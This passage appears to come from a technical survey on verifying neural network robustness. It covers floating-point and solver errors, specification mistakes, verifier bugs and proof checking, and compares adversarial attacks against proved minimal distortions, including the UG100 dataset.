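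In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how large the problem is on three trained image classifiers. The paper tested an incomplete certifier that bounds how steeply the scores can change. The certifier calculates in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. In single precision, a search found false certificates at L2 radii between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. In half precision (16 bits), the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009, large enough to affect a minimum reported to three decimals. At the radii normally used for these networks, a search over ordinary 8-bit test images found no false certificates in single precision.

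These results suggest that rounding rarely affects the third decimal of a minimum for a normally trained single-precision network. They are weaker evidence for complete verifiers, because their proofs lack the extra safety margin of an incomplete method. They also do not extend to networks from an untrusted source. Murray added large constants to an MNIST network that nearly cancelled in exact arithmetic but amplified the rounding errors. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates at a radius of 0.3.

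Reporting a slightly smaller radius than the verifier proved does not solve the problem, as Jia and Rinard point out, because nothing guarantees that the reduction is large enough. They suggest three alternatives:

- Solve the MILP in exact rational arithmetic. This is likely to be slow, and the result applies only if the deployed network also calculates exactly.
- Round every bound in the safe direction, and include the network's own rounding errors in the bounds. The result then holds only for the inference software that the analysis describes.
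- Restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid of values, so that the software can remove any rounding error from the result.

Some verifiers now account for the network's rounding, but with serious limitations. According to Murray, FMIPVerify extends the MILP approach to floating-point networks, but its tests used images of only 7 × 7 pixels. ERAN handles larger networks but is incomplete. In Murray's tests on five single-precision networks, ERAN kept between 1.3% and 99.6% of its real-arithmetic verified accuracy when it accounted for rounding. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four of the networks and 76.6% on the fifth, but it is also incomplete. α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT still assume real arithmetic.

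General-purpose software verifiers can instead analyse the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 problems. One, CBMC, answered 371 correctly and 121 incorrectly in its basic configuration. Another, ESBMC, made no errors but solved only 162.

A bound on the network's rounding error can also keep the lower end of a bracket valid for the deployed network. If the error in the margin is at most δ throughout the ball, the verifier can check whether the true margin ever falls to δ or below, instead of to zero. An UNSAT result then rules out adversarial examples in the ball for the deployed network too, as long as the verifier's own arithmetic is sound. With δ = 0.001, this lowers the largest provable radius in the example network by only 0.00017. Murray's certifier uses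 the same principle, and most of the work is proving a small enough δ.

### Solver tolerances and stopping rules

MILP solvers work in floating point, so they accept values very close to 0 or 1 for the binary variable s that sets a ReLU's phase. If u is 10,000 and the solver accepts s = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint h ≤ u·s becomes h ≤ 0.1, and an inactive ReLU can output 0.1. An active ReLU can output 0.1 more than it should if l is −10,000 and s is 0.99999, because the constraint h ≤ z − l·(1 − s) becomes h ≤ z + 0.1.

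With these bounds on both ReLUs of the example network, a solver could report a minimum of 0.767 instead of 0.833. The encoding would give a margin of zero at (0.767, 0.767), where the true margin is 0.4. With the bounds computed for the box from −1 to 1, the same tolerance would lower the reported minimum by only about 0.00002. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more accurate as well as faster to compute.

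Tolerances loosen the constraints, so errors from them make the reported minimum too low. Such an error is detectable when the network still assigns the witness its original class. The solver's lower bound may still be valid. Solving the linear program for the activation region of a real adversarial example gives a usable upper bound and needs no binary variables. In the example, this would give the bracket [0.767, 0.833]. Repeating the search with tighter bounds would narrow the bracket.

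Other numerical errors can make the minimum too high. A solver may wrongly report that a case has no solution and discard the nearest adversarial point with it. The reported witness then passes every check because it is a real adversarial example, though not the closest one. The computed bounds l and u can also be slightly too tight, so it is sensible to widen them a little before using them in the encoding.

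A stopping rule can also leave more uncertainty than the reported digits suggest. MILP solvers usually stop when the gap between their lower and upper bounds is small relative to the objective. A gap of 1% on an L1 distance of 7.5 is 0.075, which is 75 times a claimed precision of 0.001. Bisection over a grid with steps of 0.002 is too coarse to justify reporting a minimum of 0.0374. A report should give both bounds, L and U, particularly if timeouts left them far apart.

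### Errors in the specification

A verifier can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. The table lists five common errors and how to detect them.

| Error | Effect on the reported minimum | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on pixel values | Can be too low | A pixel of the witness is below 0 or above 1 |
| Distance measured after normalization | Wrong scale, usually too high | The distance between the original pixel values is different |
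| A tie counts as a change of class | Can be too low | The deployed network keeps the original class |
| One target class reported as the untargeted minimum | Can be too high | An attack on another class succeeds at a smaller distance |
| Pixels treated as real numbers when the images have 8 bits | Can be too low | The witness keeps its original class after rounding to 8 bits |

Without limits on pixel values, the upper bound may be wrong, but an UNSAT answer is still valid for real images because it covers them along with many impossible ones.

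Normalization is easy to overlook because it often happens outside the network file. A typical MNIST program subtracts about 0.13 from each pixel and divides by about 0.31. A distance of 0.1 between normalized images is then 0.031 in the original pixels, so reading the normalized distance as a pixel distance makes the network look about three times as robust as it is. For colour images, the divisor often differs between the red, green and blue channels, in which case no single factor converts an L-infinity radius back to the original pixels.

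Normalization also changes the valid pixel range. After the MNIST normalization, black is −0.42 and white is 2.81. If the program still limits pixels to between 0 and 1, every black pixel has to change by at least 0.42, and the reported minimum is far too high. Because normalization is linear, it can be added to the network as an extra first layer. The safest approach is to do this and state the whole problem in the original pixels.

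A tie matters when the deployed program resolves it in favour of the original class. Solving again with the margin required to be at most −0.001 instead of zero tests for this. In the example network, the minimum moves from 0.8333 to 0.8335, so the tie hardly matters. A large jump would mean that the original class is only tied, not beaten, near the reported witness. The stricter condition is suitable only for finding a witness. The UNSAT query should still count ties, because otherwise it would exclude points with margins between −0.001 and zero.

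Targeted minima can also differ because of how the program defines success. Tjeng and colleagues require the target class to have the highest score of all classes. A simpler constraint requires it only to score at least as high as the original class, which can give a smaller minimum because a third class is allowed to score highest. Apart from ties, the smallest value over all the wrong classes is the same under both definitions, so the difference matters only when reporting or comparing minima for individual targets.

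### Images with 8-bit pixels

The L-infinity distance between two 8-bit images is a multiple of 1/255. If the real-valued minimum is 0.010, which is 2.55/255, the nearest adversarial 8-bit image is at least 3/255 away, or about 0.0118.

The nearest adversarial 8-bit image may be more than three levels away, because rounding up gives only a lower bound. A thin adversarial region can pass between the points of the 8-bit grid without containing any of them. For example, if a network with one input misclassifies only values between 10.2/255 and 10.8/255, the real-valued minimum distortion from black is 10.2/255, but no adversarial 8-bit image exists.

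To get an upper bound for image files, one can round the witness to the nearest pixel levels and run the network again. If the rounded image still gets a different class from the original, its distance from the original is an upper bound. If it doesn't, an attack restricted to whole levels may find an adversarial image nearby. Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a level, or 0.002, but in L1 these changes can total about 1.5 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

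In L-infinity, working with 8-bit images can make the proof easier. If an attack finds an adversarial image file three levels away, an UNSAT answer at 2/255 proves that no adversarial file is closer, because no image file lies strictly between two and three levels. If the real-valued minimum is 2.55 levels, this query is well below the radii at which proofs are hardest. If that minimum is below two levels, the query returns SAT, and the user then needs a MILP that restricts pixels to whole levels, which adds many integer variables to the search.

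### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and their mistakes are hard to notice when no attack finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to catch such mistakes. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of each input region and to resist attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, all of which strong attacks had failed to find, including one attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start. Since each of these problems has a known counterexample, a verifier that answers UNSAT on any of them is wrong.

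The verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all gave false UNSAT answers. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library they both used, auto_LiRPA, which computed wrong bounds for some average-pooling layers. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's errors occurred on networks with tanh units and on vision transformers, and Zhou and colleagues did not establish the cause.

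No verifier gave a false UNSAT answer on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling, which are the networks that most exact minima come from. This is reassuring, but the verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples and often reached no answer within 100 seconds, so many of the problems did not test whether a completed proof was correct.

The annual competition now includes problems of this kind. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues included a version of SoundnessBench in which every problem had a counterexample. The 2026 competition added a residual network to that benchmark. Another 2026 benchmark turns 100 random 3SAT formulas into ReLU networks. Half the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the correct answer to every query is known in advance.

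Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results for each tool in the main 2026 competition. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV had none, α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, nnenum had 58 and NeuralSAT had 94. The count includes SAT answers without a counterexample, so it doesn't show how many UNSAT answers were false. For most problems the true answer is unknown, so the organizers can detect a false UNSAT only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They plan to explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions.

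### Proofs that another program can check

Users need to trust a verifier much less if it returns a proof with its UNSAT answer. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such proofs for Marabou. Each proof is a tree of the verifier's case splits, and the linear constraints alone rule out the case at each leaf. A separate proof checker confirms that the cases are exhaustive and that each one is impossible.

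At radius 0.8, the proof for the example network needs only the split on h1. As before, the bound h2 ≤ 2.6 rules out the case with h1 inactive. With h1 active, an adversarial point needs 4·x1 + 2·x2 ≥ 5. Multiplying x1 ≤ 0.8 by 4 and x2 ≤ 0.8 by 2 and adding the results gives 4·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 4.8, a contradiction.

The multipliers are the evidence that this case is impossible, known as a Farkas certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general test. For constraints written as A·v ≤ b, where v contains all the variables, the checker needs a list of multipliers λ that passes three tests:

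1. No multiplier is negative.
2. All the variables cancel, so λᵀA = 0.
3. The right-hand side is negative, so λᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives "0 is at most a negative number", so the constraints cannot all hold. In the example, λ is (4, 2, 1) for the constraints x1 ≤ 0.8, x2 ≤ 0.8 and −4·x1 − 2·x2 ≤ −5, and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.2. If a faulty verifier returned UNSAT at radius 0.875 with the same multipliers, the sum would be 0 ≤ 0.25, which is not a contradiction, and the checker would reject the proof.

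The checker is much simpler than the verifier, since it only follows a tree and adds up constraints. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives this as the main reason for using proofs. Verifiers are too complex and heavily optimized to prove correct, but proving the checker correct is feasible. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also be wrong. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with one written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and formally proves the new checker sound. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes certificates made of exact fractions, so that rounding cannot affect the check.

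The main practical obstacle is proof size, which grows with the number of case splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing unnecessary parts of a proof, which reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

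Few verifiers produce proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as only a long-term goal. A valid proof does not rule out errors in the specification, such as a radius in the wrong units. It applies to the network in real arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

### A checking procedure

To check a published minimum, a reviewer needs the network, the original input, the witness, both ends of the bracket and the norm. The checks below start with the easiest.

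1. **Test the program on a known answer.** On the example network, it should return 5/6 in L-infinity, √5/2 in L2 and 5/4 in L1. This quickly exposes many errors in the encoding, but not bugs in layers that the example lacks.
2. **Rerun the witness.** Use the deployed software and the original pixels. Check the class, the pixel range and the distance, then repeat the check after rounding to 8 bits if the inputs are image files.
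3. **Attack below the claimed minimum.** Search within L from many random starting points and for every wrong class. One success disproves the lower bound. Failure is weak evidence, as the planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues show.
4. **Compare the norms.** If the minima for the same input are known in several norms, they must satisfy the inequalities between norms. An L2 minimum of 0.07 and an L-infinity minimum of 0.08 cannot both be right.
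5. **Use a second tool.** The two brackets must overlap. If they do not, at least one tool is wrong, and rerunning the closer witness may show which.
6. **Request a proof.** Ask for a proof of the UNSAT answer at L, covering every wrong class, and check it with a separate program.

The second tool should share as little code as possible with the first. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling bug, because both depended on the same library. MarabouOpt and MIPVerify, which Strong and colleagues compared, are a better pair for small networks because MarabouOpt runs its own search and MIPVerify uses a general MILP solver. The two programs should also read the network and the specification independently, since a shared conversion script would pass the same mistake to both.

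The second tool can check the lower bound with one query at L for each wrong class, without repeating the whole search. Rerunning the witness already confirms the upper bound. Similarly, a fast verifier can find the bracket without producing proofs, and Marabou can then generate proofs only for the final queries. Those queries are among the hardest in the search, so if they take too long, the user can choose a smaller L and accept a wider bracket that has a proof.

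## Ground-truth adversarial examples and what they show about attacks

To measure how much an attack overestimates the minimum distance, researchers need ground-truth adversarial examples, which a complete verifier has proved to be the closest to the original input, up to a stated precision. Two collections exist, one with 189 examples from 2017 and the other, UG100, with about 35,000 from 2022.

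### The first ground-truth examples

Carlini and colleagues originally titled their 2017 paper "Ground-truth adversarial examples". They trained a fully connected MNIST network with three hidden layers of 24 ReLUs and about 20,000 weights, which classified 97% of digits correctly. They also trained a second version with the adversarial training method that Madry and colleagues had published the same year.

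They picked ten test images and searched for the nearest adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes. With two networks and two norms, L1 and L-infinity, this made 360 runs. Each run started with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to minimize

distance(x, x′) + c·max(highest other score − target score, 0).

The second term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the distance. Bisection with Reluplex then narrowed the bracket to 0.001. The table gives averages over the runs that finished.

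| Network | Norm | Runs finished | Attack distance | Minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Normal | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column is the average of each run's percentage improvement over the attack, which can differ from the percentage difference between the two average distances. In the bottom row, these averages differ by only 1.2%, so the largest relative improvements must have come mainly from runs with small distances.

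The finished runs give 189 proved minima. The paper also gives averages over all 90 runs in each group, but these are not exact, because they use the upper end of the last bracket as the minimum whenever a run timed out. On the normal network in L-infinity, the average improvement over all 90 runs is 6.0%, about half the figure for the finished runs. The averages imply an improvement of only about 2% in the 52 unfinished runs, but this reflects only what Reluplex had found when time ran out, so it does not show that the attack was more accurate in the difficult cases.

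The finished runs are also not a random sample, so the proved minima come mostly from cases in which an adversarial example was nearby. On the normal network in L-infinity, the average attack distance was 0.042 in the finished runs and, by the same arithmetic, about 0.078 in the unfinished ones. In L1, the averages were 1.94 and about 8.

### How far the attack was from the minimum

In L-infinity, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average for both networks. In L1, it came within about 6% on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues disregard the L1 result for the normal network because only six runs finished. The true error may be slightly larger than these averages, since the bracket is 0.001 wide, or 2.6% of the average minimum of 0.038.

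In many cases the error was much larger than the average, with the ground-truth example 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, as it had on the example network.

Gradient descent converged to the ground-truth example when its starting point was moved a small step towards that example. Random steps did not help much, probably because a random step in 784 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Gradient descent could therefore reach the nearest adversarial example, but only from a starting point chosen with knowledge of that example.

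If the attack did badly on an image for one target class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the ground-truth examples had 21% to 47% less L-infinity distortion than the attack's. The 90 runs in each group therefore provide much less information than 90 independent runs would, and ten images are too few to estimate the average error precisely.

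Carlini and colleagues think the results support Madry and colleagues' hypothesis that gradient-based attacks are "universal", meaning that defending against them also protects against other attacks. The average error of 12% is consistent with this. But the errors of 30% and 40%, on a network with only 72 ReLUs, show that the distance found by a single attack is an unreliable estimate of the minimum for a particular image.

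### What adversarial training changed

In L-infinity, Reluplex finished the same 35 cases on both networks, which allows a direct comparison.

| Network | Attack distance | Minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.18 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

Adversarial training raised the average minimal distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, an increase of 323%. The paper reports an improvement of 423%, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages.

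The attack alone would have given almost the same factor, 4.3, but the proofs guarantee that no future attack can undo the gain in these 35 cases. This mattered in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had just broken seven of the defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. As far as Carlini and colleagues knew, this was the first proof that a defence not designed to be provable increased robustness.

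The attack overestimated the minimal distortion by about as much on the adversarially trained network as on the other one. This suggests that adversarial training does more than make a network harder to attack with gradients. If that were its only effect, the overestimate should have been much larger on the adversarially trained network.

The factor of 4.2 may be too high for the other 55 cases. Over all 90 cases, adversarial training raised the average attack distance from 0.063 to 0.219, a factor of 3.5. These distances are only upper bounds on the minimal ones, but they suggest that adversarial training helped less where the normal network was already more robust.

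Adversarial training reduced the minimal distortion in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average in those cases. A higher average across all inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that each input became safer. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences on large sets of inputs, although they leave open how to choose a good set.

Reluplex finished 81 runs on the adversarially trained network but only 38 on the normal one, and the researchers could not explain why. They counted how many ReLUs changed phase between each input and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. However, ReLUs that change phase only elsewhere in the ball around the input are also unstable, and this count omits them. The pattern does not always hold, since Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training left more queries unanswered.

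### Attacks miss most near the permitted radius

Many robustness tests fix a radius and check only whether an attack succeeds within it. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps from a random starting point and moves back into the ball of that radius around the input whenever a step leaves it. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with MIPVerify on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each given certified training for the radius shown. For every image and all four networks, MIPVerify either found an adversarial example within the radius or proved that none exists.

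| Radius | Misclassified without any change | Misclassified under PGD | Exact share with an adversarial example | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The exact share includes images that the network misclassifies without any change. The last column leaves these out, on the assumption that PGD counts all of them as successes. Among the remaining images that have an adversarial example within the radius, PGD missed about one in nine at radius 0.1 and more than two in five at radius 0.4.

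Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the vulnerable images by their exact minimum and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the permitted radius. For the same minimum, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii. More random starts would raise the success rates.

PGD succeeds only if it starts in a basin of attraction, a set of points from which its gradient steps lead to an adversarial example. When the minimal distortion is well below the attack radius, adversarial examples fill more of the ball, and their basins are usually larger.

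The example network has a minimum of 5/6, or about 0.833. Suppose PGD searches within radius 0.9, taking small steps in the direction given by the signs of the gradient:

- From a start with h1 inactive and h2 active, it ends at the corner (0.9, −0.9), where the margin is 0.2, and fails.
- From a start with both ReLUs inactive, the gradient is zero, so it never moves.
- From a start with h1 active, it reaches (0.9, 0.9), where the margin is −0.4, and succeeds.

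h1 is active in only 9.9% of the box, so ten random starts would all miss that region and fail with a probability of about 35%. At radius 1, the corner (1, −1) is adversarial, and 87.5% of starts succeed. But searching a larger radius doesn't solve the original problem, because that corner is outside the permitted radius of 0.9.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many minima as possible just inside the permitted radius, so that it looks robust under PGD but is still vulnerable. Ordinary robust training may have a milder form of this effect if it pushes adversarial examples outwards and leaves some just within the radius. Testing only at the training radius would then use PGD where it is weakest.

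### UG100, a larger set of exact distances

Marro and Lombardi built UG100 to measure attack errors on many more images, for the L-infinity norm only. They used three small architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and trained each in three ways:

- conventional training
- adversarial training with PGD, at a radius of 0.05 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10
- adversarial training with an extra penalty that keeps more ReLUs stable, followed by the removal of small weights and unnecessary ReLUs ("ReLU training" in the paper)

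The 18 networks have between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and all but one of the architectures have a single hidden layer. Finding networks that were reasonably accurate and small enough for the solver took about four months. Their small size limits their accuracy, which ranges from 84% to 96% on MNIST and from 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

For each image and network, the procedure was as follows:

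1. Run seven attacks: the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack and uniform random noise. Keep the closest adversarial example that any of them finds.
2. Run MIPVerify for up to 120 seconds within 1.05 times that example's distance. If numerical differences prevent the solver from finding a solution, try factors of 1.25, 1.5 and 2.
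3. If the solver finds a solution but does not prove it optimal, run it again for up to two hours.

Marro and Lombardi removed every image on which MIPVerify crashed for any network. This left 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, or 40,590 image-network pairs. On average, the solver failed to prove the minimum for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. That leaves about 35,000 proved minima, each with an absolute tolerance of 0.00001. The whole project, including attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour per pair.

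Each range in the table covers the three training methods. The overestimate is the average percentage by which the distortion found by the closest of the seven attacks exceeded the proved minimum. The number of ReLUs is calculated from the architecture before any pruning.

| Architecture | ReLUs | Minima proved | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 100 | 82% to 99.6% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
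| MNIST B | 256 | 75% to 86% | 3.4% to 4.8% |
| MNIST C | 288 | 86% to 97% | 4.5% to 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1,800 | 81% to 93% | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 980 | 56% to 82% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 464 | 100% | 2.1% to 3.1% |

Averaged over the networks, the attacks overestimated the minimal distortion by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster attack settings, the overestimates were 4.65% and 2.04%. The faster settings did slightly better on CIFAR-10, so giving the same attacks more time does not reliably improve them.

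Combining attacks helped much more. On MNIST, the best single attack overestimated the minimum by 10.9%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack by 17.5%. A pool of three attacks (PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge) reduced the error to 4.7%. The Brendel–Bethge attack had an error of 18.5% by itself, but removing it from the full pool raised the pool's error from 4.1% to 6.8%. An attack with a high average error can still be the best one on inputs where the others fail. Random noise and the fast gradient method added almost nothing to the pool.

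Marro and Lombardi also report that the pool came within 1/255 of the minimum for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. That margin is easy to meet when the minima are small. The fast gradient method met it for 69% of CIFAR-10 images even though it overestimated their minima by 32% on average.

PGD adversarial training increased the relative error on all six architectures. On MNIST C it rose from 4.5% to 8.8%, and on CIFAR-10 A from 1.6% to 4.4%. The 2017 experiment had found no such increase, but it used one architecture and ten images. If attacks overestimate the minimal distortion more on adversarially trained networks, attack-based comparisons exaggerate the benefit of that training. For MNIST C, the exaggeration is about 4%. This hardly matters when robustness has quadrupled, but it could reverse the ranking of two similar defences.

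These errors cover only the images with a proved minimum. On CIFAR-10 B with conventional training, the solver did not prove a minimum for 44% of the images, so the attacks' error on those is unknown.

### Estimating the minimum from an attack

Marro and Lombardi propose using attacks to estimate the minimum when an exact computation would take too long. The attack's error has to be predictable, but it need not be small. If an attack always returned a distance 10% above the minimum, dividing by 1.1 would give the exact minimum.

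To test how predictable the error is, they fitted a straight line that predicts the exact minimum from the attack distance. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the minima that the line accounts for. With the slower attack settings, the average R² was 0.992 for MNIST and 0.997 for CIFAR-10. With the faster settings, it was 0.990 and 0.998.

The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a six-core processor and a consumer GPU, while the full experiment took 45,000 core-hours. For a rough estimate of a small network's average robustness, the attacks provide most of the information.

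They also suggest a defence called Counter-Attack, which uses the estimate while a classifier is running. The program attacks each incoming image and flags it if the attack finds an image with a different class within a chosen radius. Suppose an attacker changes an image x into x′, within that radius, and the network puts x′ in a different class. Then x is within the same radius of x′ and has a different class, so an exact search around x′ would always find an adversarial example, and the program would flag x′. An ordinary attack may fail to find one, and the manipulated image then passes unflagged.

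A correction can reduce the number of missed images. Marro and Lombardi used quantile regression to fit a second kind of line, so that only 1% of the true minima should fall below the estimate. They fitted it on four fifths of the images and tested it on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth was tested once. On average, between 0.9% and 1.3% of the true minima fell below the estimate in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% did in the other.

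They also fitted a line that 99% of the minima should fall below. It was less reliable, and on one network only 90% fell below it. Such an upper estimate has little use, because the distance the attack finds is already an upper bound on the minimum for every input.

The lower estimate applies to a group of images and is not guaranteed to hold for any one of them. On the example network, the gradient attack returns a distance of 1. Reducing this by 5%, which would be a generous correction for most UG100 networks, gives an estimate of 0.95, but the point (0.9, 0.9) is adversarial and closer than that. One cannot tell from the attack's result that the estimate is too high in this case.

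This problem remains even when R² is high. At an R² of 0.99, the errors around the fitted line still have a standard deviation one tenth that of the minima. R² alone is also a poor measure of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random noise had an R² of 0.91 with the slower settings, although its distances were on average about 13 times the true minima.

The correction also depends on conditions that may not hold in practice:

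- **It needs exact minima for calibration.** Marro and Lombardi fitted a separate line for each network, using up to about 1,800 images. At roughly one core-hour per image, this takes up to about 2,000 core-hours. For a network too large for exact computation, nobody can fit the line or check it.
- **It may not transfer to other networks.** The average overestimate ranged from 0.3% to 8.8% across the 18 networks, so a correction fitted on one could be far too small for another.
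- **The calibration images exclude the hardest cases.** Images without a proved minimum took no part in the fit. The unfinished runs from 2017 had much larger attack distances than the finished ones, so the excluded images may well behave differently.
- **It assumes ordinary inputs.** The 1% error rate applies to images like those in the test set. Someone trying to deceive the classifier can look for inputs on which the attack does unusually badly.

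Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that ordinary attacks provide no formal guarantee and that their measurements may not generalize to other data or networks. The estimate can still help with planning by identifying images whose minimal distortion is probably close to a radius of interest, which makes them worth computing exactly.

### How researchers have used exact minima since

UG100 is freely available. *UG100 Dataset* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022) contains the adversarial examples from all seven attacks and from MIPVerify, along with their distances and the solver's bounds and running times. A Python package, *UG100* (Marro and Lombardi, 2022), indexes the results by each image's position in the MNIST or CIFAR-10 test set. It doesn't include the original images, which users have to download separately.

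A researcher can test a new attack by running it on the same networks and images and comparing its distances with the proved minima. For cases the solver did not finish, the researcher can compare the distances with the solver's lower and upper bounds on the minimum. A distance clearly below the proved lower bound would mean there is an error in the attack, the distance calculation or the proof.

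Even so, UG100 does not seem to have become a standard test for attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent comparison, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. It describes the minimum distance as unknown and instead uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each image as the best available estimate.

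They then scored each attack by its curve of robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the attack as the permitted radius grows. The score is

(ρ·ε − A) / (ρ·ε − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on unmodified images and ε is the smallest radius at which the combined attacks succeed on every image. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε, and A* is the area for the combined attacks. An attack that always matches the best distance scores 1.

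An attack can score 1 without finding the true minimum. Suppose the combined attacks find distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 on three correctly classified images, and the true minima are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The combined attacks score 1 by definition, but they would score 0.8 against the true minima. Adding more attacks can reduce this error, but measuring what remains requires exact minima. The paper at one point calls the combined result an "empirical lower bound", although it is an upper bound on the true minimum.

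Cinà and colleagues had good reason to use large networks, since attacks that work well on a network with one hidden layer may not work well on deployed networks. But they also found five programming errors in published attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. A small, fixed set of proved minima would therefore be a useful test for such code before anyone ran it on larger networks.

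*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also uses several distance-minimizing attacks to estimate how robust accuracy changes with perturbation size. The distances these attacks find are upper bounds on the minimal distortion, so the resulting curve can overstate a network's robustness at any radius but cannot understate it.

In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) tried to bound the minimal adversarial distortion from both sides by combining iterative attacks with a certification method. The attacks worked well, but the certification method fell short of their expectations.

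More recently, researchers have used exact minima to test verifiers, as in the near-boundary queries of Troxell and colleagues. That group computes the minima for its own test networks, so this use doesn't depend on the earlier collections.
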